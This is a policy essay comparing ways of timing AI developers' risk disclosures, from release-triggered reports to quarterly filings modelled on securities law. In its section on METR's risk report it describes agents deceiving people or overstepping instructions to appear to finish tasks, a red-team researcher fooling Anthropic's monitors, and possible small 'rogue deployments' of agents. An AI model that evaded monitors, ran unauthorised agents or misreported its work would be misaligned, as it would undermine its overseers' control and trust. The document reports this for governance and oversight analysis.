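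Greenblatt suggests two other deadlines. Companies could report every quarter, which he prefers, or within a set time after each release, perhaps a month. Either would let staff write the report after the rush of a release. He would also require the next quarterly report to cover any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the company's public models and that staff have used for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, this rule could apply only above an absolute level of capability, and companies could wait a few months before publishing, which would also protect their launch plans.

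He doesn't want internal deployment to trigger a report, at least while progress stays gradual. The rush would be worse, companies would fight any duty to reveal models they hadn't launched, and the rule would get more complicated as companies changed how they train and use their models.

### The safety margin a calendar needs

Greenblatt acknowledges that under a quarterly rule, a company may start using a dangerous model the day after it reports. Regulators then have to judge that model using evidence about an earlier one. He thinks this is acceptable if progress is slow and continuous and if safety measures have enough margin to still work for the models a company might plausibly train in the next six months.

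A six-month margin is large at the current rate of progress, but a jump like the one to Claude Opus 4.6 would use up most of it between one quarterly report and the next. With METR's doubling time of 129 days, the length of task that models can do grows by a factor of about 2.7 in six months. With Opus 4.6, it grew by a factor of 2.4 in two and a half months.

Greenblatt also says that reports would have to become more frequent if AI sped up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which suggests that this may already be happening there. If quarterly reports suited the old rate, a report every six or seven weeks would suit the new one. Reporting that often would somewhat weaken the argument that a calendar rule makes reports less rushed.

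One commenter on the post pointed out that compulsory risk assessments before release might discourage release, making a company more likely to keep its best models private while they rapidly improve one another. The US government's actions in June strengthen this worry, because they made launching a model riskier than keeping it private. Anthropic's Model 2 shows how useful a model can be to a company that never sells it.

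The other commenter would focus on organisations rather than models. An auditor would examine a company's policies on when to test, what to disclose and when to disclose it, and check that staff follow them. The commenter compares this to an audit Anthropic has had of its management system against an ISO standard, but adds that ISO audits of that kind don't cover what matters most here. An organisational audit would help with poorly chosen tests, which neither a release trigger nor a calendar trigger prevents.

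OpenAI partly accepts the case for reporting on a calendar, including its central point that some important risks can arise without a launch. It acknowledges in its proposal that evaluations tied to deployment may not show governments how capabilities change over time. It would therefore add periodic assessments by certified outside assessors, who would look first at progress towards AI that improves itself, highly capable internal deployments, the security of model weights and companies' monitoring of their own models. OpenAI doesn't say how often these assessments would happen, and the findings would go to CAISI rather than the public.

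### Two calendar reports in practice

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the most ambitious attempt so far to assess risk across companies over a period, in this case February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used the models in-house. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the assessment.

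METR measured ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of their internal use. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding software flaws or rewriting a program. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

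METR also collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

The companies' monitoring was uneven. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned this in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read those notes as they can read much of a model's reasoning.

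METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The internal agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

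A system card couldn't easily support a conclusion like this, because the conclusion depends on the model and also on what a company's agents have permission to do, who watches them and how the company would react. METR says periodic assessment looks much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public launch. METR is judging its own project, but it also tests individual models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so it has experience with both approaches.

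The process had serious limits, which the person who ran it describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each question in advance by tying it to misalignment, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. The companies could redact whatever they had shared, and for months only a tiny group inside METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors.

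It was also slow. The assessment period ended 20 days after Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview, but METR took another 64 days to publish. Anthropic had announced the model six weeks before that publication, so the company's launch documents gave earlier warning of Mythos.

This weakness is a matter of arithmetic. For a quarterly report to warn the public about a model, the report's cut-off date must fall after internal use begins, and publication must come before the launch. If internal use starts at a random point in a 91-day quarter, the chance of this depends on how long it lasts and how long the report takes to come out:

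| Internal use before launch | Published at once | Published after 30 days | Published after 64 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days (Mythos Preview) | 46% | 13% | 0% |
| 90 days | 99% | 66% | 29% |
| 180 days (roughly GPT-4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 64-day column uses the delay of METR's report. The figures favor calendar reporting, since they count a report even if the developer had been using the model for only a day. A quarterly report with a 30-day delay is certain to come in time only if internal use lasts at least 121 days. If companies waited a few months before publishing, as Greenblatt suggests they might, published reports would give no early warning for most shorter periods of internal use, although a regulator could still receive the report confidentially.

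Anthropic's own risk reports have a similar record. The next full report after February's came in August, at the long end of the company's three-to-six-month range. In between, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It published a risk update with the Mythos Preview announcement, so a report tied to a launch filled at least part of the gap. But the public learned of Model 2 only from the August report.

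A regular report also gives reviewers recurring work. METR lists a review of the February report's section on automated research, published on 8 May, and reviews of two sections of the August report, published on 20 October and 5 November. These took roughly two to three months, which would be hard to fit between finishing a model and launching it. That is some evidence for Greenblatt's view that careful work needs a different timetable, but it also means readers waited that long to learn what an independent reviewer thought.

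### Reporting on how a company uses its models

Charnock and colleagues focus on what a company lets a model do more than on whether the company has released it. They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. The definition deliberately includes models that customers can also use.

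Reporting on a calendar covers a gap that a release trigger leaves. Suppose a company launches a model in March and publishes a thorough system card, then in May lets the model change its training code without human review. The risk has gone up, even though the model is the same and there is no new launch. The company might mention the change in both California's quarterly summaries and the EU's Model Report, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither set of rules specifies what a developer should disclose about internal use.

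The proposed disclosures would fall into four categories. *Capabilities* covers how internal models compare with public ones and how they score on relevant benchmarks. *Usage* covers the models' tasks and how closely people supervise them. *Safety mitigations* covers how the developer monitors its models, whether it has tried to train or prompt a model to fool that monitoring, and how the model scores on tests of misalignment. *Governance* includes which uses the developer forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly.

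These categories change at different speeds. Rules about who has access may stay the same for a year, while a benchmark score can be out of date within weeks. The proposed schedule of reporting at each major update or after 90 days, whichever is sooner, is useful for these scores, which would come from public tests such as RE-Bench, for AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, for software engineering.

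"Whichever is sooner" combines the two triggers sensibly. A major update triggers a report at once, and the combined effect of many small changes is reported within 90 days. Someone must still decide what counts as "major", and a developer could delay a report by calling every update minor. But the delay would be at most 90 days, whereas under a pure release trigger the developer could report nothing for as long as it kept the model in-house.

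The burden of regular reporting is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues admit that these benchmarks take a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably, but they think regular reporting would be manageable because developers already run them for launches. They also acknowledge that the best models may be close to the maximum score. If so, forecasters would soon learn very little from the scores, however often developers reported them.

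### Four models in seven weeks

Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. The last came out on 18 November. If the launches were evenly spaced, there was one about every 16 days. That pace is difficult both for reporting at each release and for reporting on a calendar.

Under a strict release trigger, Google would have owed four reports. Its staff would have been writing one report while testing the model for the next, which is when rushed work seems most likely. If the government took 30 days to review each model, it would have had about two under review at any time. If it could only review one at a time, the four reviews would have taken 120 days, and under OpenAI's time limit Google could have launched any model CAISI hadn't finished reviewing. Thresholds for re-evaluation would help if some of the four models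 were small variations on the others, but not if each was a real advance.

A quarterly report would have been easier to write and could have compared all four launches. But the seven weeks began around the end of September, so the launches would all have fallen between two calendar-quarter cut-off dates. A report on the final quarter, published 30 days after the quarter ended, would have come out on 30 January, 73 days after the last launch and about four months after the first.

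The September report could have been more useful if it had covered internal models. If Google's staff had already been using the November model by 30 September, a report published a month later would have described it 19 days before launch. A calendar rule that covered only released models would have caused the same delay without giving this advance notice.

Greenblatt's other option, a deadline one month after release, would work fairly well here. With launches every 16 days, Google could have covered the first two models in one report and the last two in another, halving the number of reports and giving staff a month to write each one. But customers would already have the models when each report arrived, so it would be too late for a regulator to delay their release.

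### Facts that would favour each trigger

Early warning depends most on how long companies use their models before launch, and companies could easily publish the relevant dates. If that period is typically four months or more, quarterly reports will nearly always arrive before launch. If it is closer to the six weeks for Mythos Preview, they usually won't, and a report at launch will often come first.

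The choice also depends on whether the models involved in serious incidents were public at the time, which a register of incidents could record. If most incidents resemble the escapes and hidden actions at Anthropic, that favours a calendar rule covering internal models. Reporting at release makes more sense if most are jailbreaks by customers, because the safeguards are in place by then and someone can test them.

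People are also largely guessing about how much late changes to a model matter. A developer could run the same tests on an interim snapshot and on the version it launches, and publish both sets of results. Similar results would mean that early reports are a good guide to the final product, while a large difference would strengthen the case for waiting until release, at least for risks that begin when customers start using the model.

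An outside reviewer could test Greenblatt's claim about haste in a similar way, by comparing the system cards Anthropic publishes at launch with its periodic risk reports. The reviewer could count the errors in each, the planned tests Anthropic left out, and the corrections it later had to make. If the system cards are just as good, much of the case against a release trigger disappears.

The choice also depends heavily on whether the regulator can delay a launch. If it can, a report before launch lets it prevent harm that might already have happened by the time a report arrived a month later. If it can't, as under OpenAI's proposal, a report before launch mainly gives defenders a little more time to prepare, and a developer might reasonably ask for the extra month to write a better one.

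## The case for notice before and during training

Reports tied to a launch or a fixed schedule mostly describe models that already exist. A notice before training could arrive months earlier, while outsiders still have time to prepare. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) sets out what such a notice could contain. The paper builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The companies promised to assess risks "before and during training", as appropriate, and to share what they couldn't publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

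### Eight things a company could report

| What the company reports | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end of training | When testers need to be ready, and how fast the company is moving |
| Expected compute | Whether the run will cross a legal threshold |
| Pre-training data | Particular dangers, such as biological ability from biological sequence data |
| Expected capability and risk level | What the company itself predicts, for comparison with later results |
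| Plans for monitoring the run | Whether the company is likely to notice a surprise in time |
| The cluster's location, owner, energy source and computing power | Who is responsible, and whether the compute figure is plausible |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | How hard the model would be to steal or sabotage |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Whether the testing will be serious |

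In the invented case, notice of a large training run raised the forecast from 10% to 18%, which was too little to change the regulator's decision. Early notice is useful mainly because it gives people time to prepare. A testing team that learns in March that training will end in August can hire staff and build new tests. Belfield is also thinking of slower preparations, including those by police forces, schools and job centres.

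Naming the testers in advance makes it harder for a company to cut their time later without anyone noticing. A company could also commit to an uplift study, which works like a randomised trial. Such a study gives better evidence than an automated test, but takes longer and can cost more. A public commitment lets outsiders check whether the company ran the study.

Several of the figures constrain one another. The compute of a run is roughly the cluster's maximum speed, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. If a cluster can do 10²⁰ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that, it reaches 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A company that reported this cluster, 10²⁶ operations and a 120-day run would need to explain the discrepancy, because the cluster could do four times as much in 120 days.

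The amount of data gives another check. Pre-training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so 10²⁶ operations on 18 trillion tokens imply a model with about 900 billion parameters. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, then suggest how well it should perform, though they predict dangerous abilities less reliably. Belfield would compare this with the capability the company says it expects. Outsiders can have more confidence in the dates, compute, data size and expected capability if all four are consistent, and a regulator can ask about any inconsistency.

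This would catch mistakes and careless lies, but a company that understated everything consistently would pass. The cluster is the hardest part to hide. Belfield points out that satellite images can show gas turbines or a connection to a power plant, and the size of a cluster limits how much compute a company can have used.

Belfield argues that reporting would add little work because companies already have all the information. That is convincing for a first notice, but Belfield sets no deadline for that notice and does not require companies to update it when their plans change. The paper also leaves much of the question in its title unanswered. Belfield accepts that companies may see five of the eight items as commercially sensitive, and concludes for each that someone must weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, but does not do so.

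Kolt and colleagues want governments to receive more technical detail, including the model's architecture and training objectives, such as the reward functions that determine which behaviour reinforcement learning strengthens. A regulator would learn more about post-training from this than from Belfield's list.

Notice could also lead to stricter rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path in which companies first notify the government of planned runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually they might need approval to start. A regulator would then have to allow or forbid a run based on predictions about a model that didn't exist yet, so errors in those predictions would have far worse consequences than under notice alone.

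### The American attempt

Before Belfield wrote, the United States had tried to make companies report on training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Companies had to report current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities such as self-replication or helping with biological weapons.

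Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could do 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), with reports every quarter:

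- A company would email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned one in the next six months. Large clusters would require the same notice.
- BIS would reply with questions about training, security, ownership of the weights, red-team results and other safety matters. The company would have 30 days to answer.
- If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them. It would have 7 days to answer any follow-up questions.

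BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person.

Because each notice covered the next six months and a new one was due every three, a company that planned a run at least six months in advance would have first reported it three to six months before it began. The rule gave less warning of runs planned at short notice. A company that decided in late April to train a model and started in June could have waited until 15 July to report it.

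If this rule had been in force in early 2026, and Mythos Preview's training exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to notify BIS by 15 January, 40 days before its staff started using the model and 82 days before the announcement. The 82 days would be enough for the defenders in the invented case, who need 60.

However, BIS would have learned little from the email itself. In 2024 BIS could write that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A one-gigawatt cluster with recent chips can do very roughly 10²¹ operations a second, so at 40% of that speed it would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about three days. By 2026, every leading developer would probably have been sending a similar email each quarter, whether or not its next model was unusual. The useful evidence would have been in the answers to BIS's questions, and BIS had no deadline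 for asking them.

The public would have learned nothing directly. BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to support national defence, and the act protects the confidentiality of what companies submit. Independent forecasters would have had to guess at the contents of those submissions from what the government did next.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version of the rule meant to carry it out. The Defense Production Act remains, and BIS read it as letting a president demand reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". If that reading is right, a later administration could revive the rule without a new statute. The voluntary 30-day access in the order of June 2026 moved the government's first look at a model much closer to launch. The European Union still requires developers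 to notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the legal compute threshold.

### Testing again as compute grows

Three leading developers used to have rules for repeating their tests for dangerous capabilities during training whenever a model's effective compute had grown by a set multiple. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for better methods, so a technique that gets the same performance from half the operations doubles effective compute.

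Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set the multiple at four and also required tests every three months. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) set it at two. Google DeepMind's first framework, announced in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), aimed for six, plus tests after every three months of fine-tuning.

These rules governed a company's own tests, but a disclosure schedule could use the same triggers. Suppose a 120-day run will use ten times the compute of the last model the company tested, with no change in methods. A twofold rule would require tests on days 24, 48 and 96, a fourfold rule on day 48, and a sixfold rule on day 72. If defenders need 60 days, a result published on day 48 gives them enough time even if the company launches the model on the day training ends. A result published on day 72 gives them enough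 time only if the company waits at least 12 days after training ends before launching.

Tests triggered by a set multiple of compute also become more frequent when progress speeds up, unlike tests scheduled by calendar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so fourfold growth takes between seven and eight months. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, fourfold growth takes half as long and the tests come twice as often.

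Anthropic had trouble following its own version. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The policy called for a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of a dangerous level, but Anthropic couldn't predict that margin with confidence.

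In October 2024 it extended the time limit to six months because the shorter limit had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. This slightly weakens Greenblatt's argument for calendar deadlines, since people can also rush to meet a quarterly deadline. But missing a quarterly deadline by three days does less damage to the business than delaying a launch.

All three companies have since changed their approach. Anthropic's current policy has no compute multiple and relies on periodic risk reports and updates on individual models. Since July 2026, a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the newest information in the old one could be about seven months old. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, the old report would then understate capability by a factor of about three.

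OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents that only its staff use, and updates that are much more capable than expected. OpenAI tests a snapshot during development only if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

In *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promises protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That sounds broader than testing at every sixfold increase, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that the company had missed a test. Google DeepMind updated the framework in April 2026. A review of the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that it is an improvement overall but still relies on the company's internal judgement.

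### Where a training run begins and ends

OpenAI's explanation for its change points to the main technical problem with notice before training. It wrote in 2025 that it was deploying better models more often because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". Compute thresholds are easiest to defend when a developer trains a model once, in one long run, and then sells it. Omaar (2024) had already objected to them in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

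Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as one run. The BIS proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning. But its threshold applied to each run, while the threshold in Biden's order applied to all the compute used to train a model. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ is above the order's threshold, but under the BIS wording the company could argue that it had done two runs, each too small to report.

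Even the 5 × 10²⁵ figure depends on how the company counts. In reinforcement learning, a model can use much of its computing power attempting tasks, and the developer may discard many of the attempts. A company that counted only the attempts used to update the model would report less compute than one that counted them all.

Continual updates cause a different problem. If a company improves the same model every few weeks, the start and end dates on Belfield's list no longer mean much, and no single update may be large enough to trigger a notice.

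In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less compute, so a company that distils someone else's model may have a very low compute figure of its own. The low figure matters less when both models belong to the same company and the regulator already knows about the larger one.

Finally, a model can become more capable after training if users let it reason for longer, run many copies at once or give it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of capability tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". No training notice can fully account for these later gains, because nobody knows beforehand how much computing power people will use to run the model.

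Early notice is still useful. A company has to plan and pay for a very large pre-training run well in advance, and a regulator benefits from knowing about it. But a rule that covers only such runs will miss more as developers make more of their progress in other ways.

### Better triggers

The simplest repair is to count all the compute that has gone into a model, as Biden's order did, so that splitting the work into several runs would not avoid the threshold. A model that starts with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and gains 3 × 10²⁴ with each update would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ on the fourth update. The schedule also needs a rule for when later reports are due. If the next report were due at double the threshold, the company could make another 32 updates without reporting.

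Cumulative counting is hard to apply to distillation. If all of the larger model's compute counts toward the small model's total, regulators could receive notices about many harmless small models, but if none of it counts, they will miss the dangerous ones. A compromise would be to count only the compute used to generate the training data, but that is a poor measure of how much ability the small model gained.

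A company could instead report how it divides its computing power among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments, data generation and running finished models. Charnock and colleagues already want to know how much of a company's internal computing goes to its internal models. A full breakdown would be easy to report every quarter, because nobody would have to decide when a run had begun.

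Quarterly reports of training compute would also make the cluster figures more useful. A cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter. If the company reports a single run of 10²⁶ operations, that accounts for a third of the total. The rest might have gone to experiments, customers or unreported training, and a regulator could ask which. If reinforcement learning took a growing share of training compute over several quarters, forecasters could also tell that pre-training compute was becoming a worse guide to the next model.

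Neither of these repairs helps much when a model improves suddenly for the same compute, so a schedule also needs a trigger based on what the model can do. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers report "precursory capabilities", early abilities that lead towards more dangerous ones, when they first identify them and before they deploy the model. Such a rule applies whether the ability came from pre-training, distillation or longer reasoning.

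A capability trigger depends heavily on its wording and on how hard the company looks for the capability. Google DeepMind has said that it aims to tell governments when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company half marks for information sharing because of vague words such as "may" and "aim to". The warning would also come late, since the clause applies only once the risk is serious and the company has failed to reduce it.

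Silence is also hard to interpret under a capability trigger, because the company may not have run the tests. The BIS proposal had a good solution to a similar problem. After a company reported a large run or cluster, it had to write in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. A capability rule could also require a quarterly statement, naming the tests the company has run, the models it ran them on and any warning signs it found. A company that wanted to hide a dangerous result would then have to lie to the regulator instead of keeping quiet.

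## The case for copying securities disclosure

A developer that has to file a statement every quarter can hide a dangerous result only by lying or leaving something out, so scheduled disclosure works only if both are risky. American securities law has dealt with this problem since the 1930s, when Congress responded to the crash of 1929 by creating the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and making companies that sell shares to the public report to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls the result one of the few proven systems for assessing corporate risk at scale.

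A Social Science Research Council paper proposes adding AI disclosures to the SEC's existing forms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, instead proposes copying the forms into a new law about AI research.

### How listed companies report

| Form | When it is due | What it contains | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-K | Once a year, within 60 days of year-end for the largest companies | The business, its risks and full accounts | Audit of the accounts |
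| 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters, within 40 days for the largest companies | Shorter accounts and changes in the risks | A lighter review of the accounts |
| 8-K | Within four business days of certain events | The event | Usually none |

Much of what goes into these forms depends on materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its size, so even a 10% chance of losing half the business can be material. Strauss and colleagues point out that people who work on AI risk reason the same way.

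Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others require one only if they are material. Since 2023 a company has had to report a material cyberattack on an 8-K within four days of deciding that the attack is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The 30 days in Anthropic's promise about risky internal models also ran from the company's own decision, but the promise set no deadline for that decision.

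An accounting firm audits the annual accounts but not the pages describing the company's risks, where most information about dangerous models would go.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each 10-K and 10-Q personally. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They take responsibility for the internal controls that bring important information to them, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

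The SEC can sue over a false statement, and so can investors who lost money by relying on the share price. Investors usually have to show that the company lied or was reckless. But a company is liable for a material error in its prospectus, the document it publishes when it first sells shares, even if the error was an honest mistake.

Securities law does not require a company to disclose all material information. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate a central part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. If no form requires a company to disclose a danger, it can often say nothing about it.

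Regulation Fair Disclosure stops a company from telling favoured investors or analysts first. If the company deliberately gives them material news, it must publish that news at the same time. It can still talk to regulators and to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

### A quarterly filing on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* on 10 August, after several cyber incidents involving AI. The plan covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would have to publish safety frameworks that meet federal standards, and government examiners would check that they followed their frameworks. They would also have to publish test results when they release a model, issue regular risk reports,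 and tell the government promptly about safety incidents.

The filings modelled on the 10-Q and 8-K cover only the automation of AI research and development. The group gives three reasons for this focus. Automated research could speed up every other danger, perhaps faster than the government can revise its standards. As it grows, it also reduces human oversight, which makes information more necessary and leaves less chance to set up good reporting. Finally, people disagree about whether AI that improves AI will produce runaway progress or stall, and the companies holding the evidence that could settle the question have reasons to keep it private.

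Each developer would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material shift in automation. Counting from discovery improves on the SEC's cyber rule, but the company still has to recognise that the shift is material, and the blueprint does not define "material". The law would set four broad categories of information, and a regulator would decide measurement rules and other details.

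The main figures would be ones that an outsider could audit, such as the share of computing power in each category that goes to autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, for example of how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's output a human examines, and how their supervision compares with a set test of meaningful oversight. That test asks:

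- whether people can step in, and do, before the AI's work goes into the wider research process;
- whether the work arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to check each distinct action properly;
- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- whether the review rules keep people in real control of the AI's decisions.

A filing about a material change would give the new figures and say which measures in the company's safety framework the change had activated.

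The filings would be confidential, and exemptions in freedom-of-information law would protect trade secrets. The public would get only summaries of one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual government report combining information from all the companies. This is the largest departure from securities disclosure, because almost everything in a 10-Q is public. Analysts, journalists and short-sellers read a 10-Q looking for mistakes, and the share price falls if they find one. Under the blueprint, a handful of officials would have to check the filings by themselves. An independent forecaster would see a summary of the oversight figures but might never learn how fast a particular company was automating its research.

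A developer would face penalties for knowingly filing a false statement or failing to keep the required records, but not for an error it found and corrected in good faith. The group also promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, though such a disclosure could still lead to tighter reporting duties or reveal that the company had broken its own safety framework.

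In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation presented another framework on the same subject, which would require major developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). This made disclosure a separate proposal, whereas in August it had come with standards and examinations. The timing also helped, because Jay Clayton, whose task force was then working out the government's relationship with AI developers, used to chair the SEC (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

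### What an honest filing might say

Anthropic has already voluntarily published figures of roughly this kind. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The Chinese business outlet Yicai summarised the results on 18 September (吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*).

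In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means a person set a high-level goal and Claude did most of the work from start to finish, while people supervised, checked the results and made the final decisions. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

If the share had been exactly 1% in February and had grown at a steady rate, it would have doubled about every 39 days. One quarterly filing would have shown about 5% and the next 26%. The number of extra filings required in those six months would depend on how the regulator defined "material". Anthropic would have had to make four if it meant any doubling of the share, or two if it meant any rise of ten percentage points. A rule that covered only fully autonomous work would have required none.

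The oversight figures show why the promise about truthful disclosures matters. About 30,000 agents were running inside Anthropic at any time, and in August they made more than a billion decisions. Automated monitors check every action before it happens, and that month they blocked about 20,000, or 0.002%. A second set of monitors flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these go to a person after filtering and a first review.

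No supervisor could properly check each of 370 decisions a second. Unless the regulator counted a whole completed task as one "distinct action", Anthropic would have to report that it failed that part of the oversight test, and its competitors might well have to do the same. A company that feared a fine for reporting this failure would have a strong reason to define its terms in its own favor.

Anthropic acknowledges that the line between AI that collaborates and AI that leads is partly subjective, and that comparing companies would require a common method and outside verification. For the same work, one company could report 26% and another 15%. This is a good argument for the blueprint's preference for computing power, which a company can measure with less judgement. However, Anthropic's published compute figures show how much of its computing power for AI research went to safety work (about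 6% in a sample week in July), not how autonomously the AI was working.

A company's use of computing power can't be audited without proper records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company keep a database of all its computing jobs, recording the chip-hours each one used and details such as the type of work, the user and the model. The company would then publish the total for each type of use. They don't think this basic version would hold up against a company that was trying hard to cheat, as some would if the figures were meant to verify a slowdown. They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%.

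A 6% error is tolerable for spotting a large change from one quarter to the next. Classifying the chip-hours is harder. If an engineer approves a plan and an agent then works on it for three days, someone has to decide whether those chip-hours were "autonomous". Accountants have spent decades writing rules for when a company may record a sale, but AI developers have no equivalent rules.

### Using securities law itself

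Strauss and colleagues would add AI to the forms that companies already file instead of passing a new law. They want the SEC to treat AI as it treated cyberattacks in 2023, when it required companies to report material incidents promptly on the 8-K and describe their risk management each year in the 10-K. In their view, the cyber rule seems to have worked, because companies now report attacks sooner and more comparably, and appear to spend more on preventing them.

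The SEC would first issue guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. It would then add a dedicated item to the 8-K for material AI incidents. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. A new section of the 10-K would describe how a company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and which suppliers it relies on. The SEC would also prosecute companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, a practice known as AI washing.

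To show that the current forms fall short, the researchers collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, from 1,741 companies, between November 2022 and September 2025. Most reported business news such as licensing deals, partnerships and financial results, and they rarely mentioned safety. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, classified the tone of the filings that had enough text, labelling 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google together made only 56 of the filings, about 0.7%.

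The two-thirds share of positive announcements is about what one would expect if companies choose most of what they announce. It doesn't prove that they hid anything, since nobody knows how many material AI incidents there were. More than half of the Fortune 500 listed AI as a risk in their 2024 10-Ks, but much of the wording was boilerplate.

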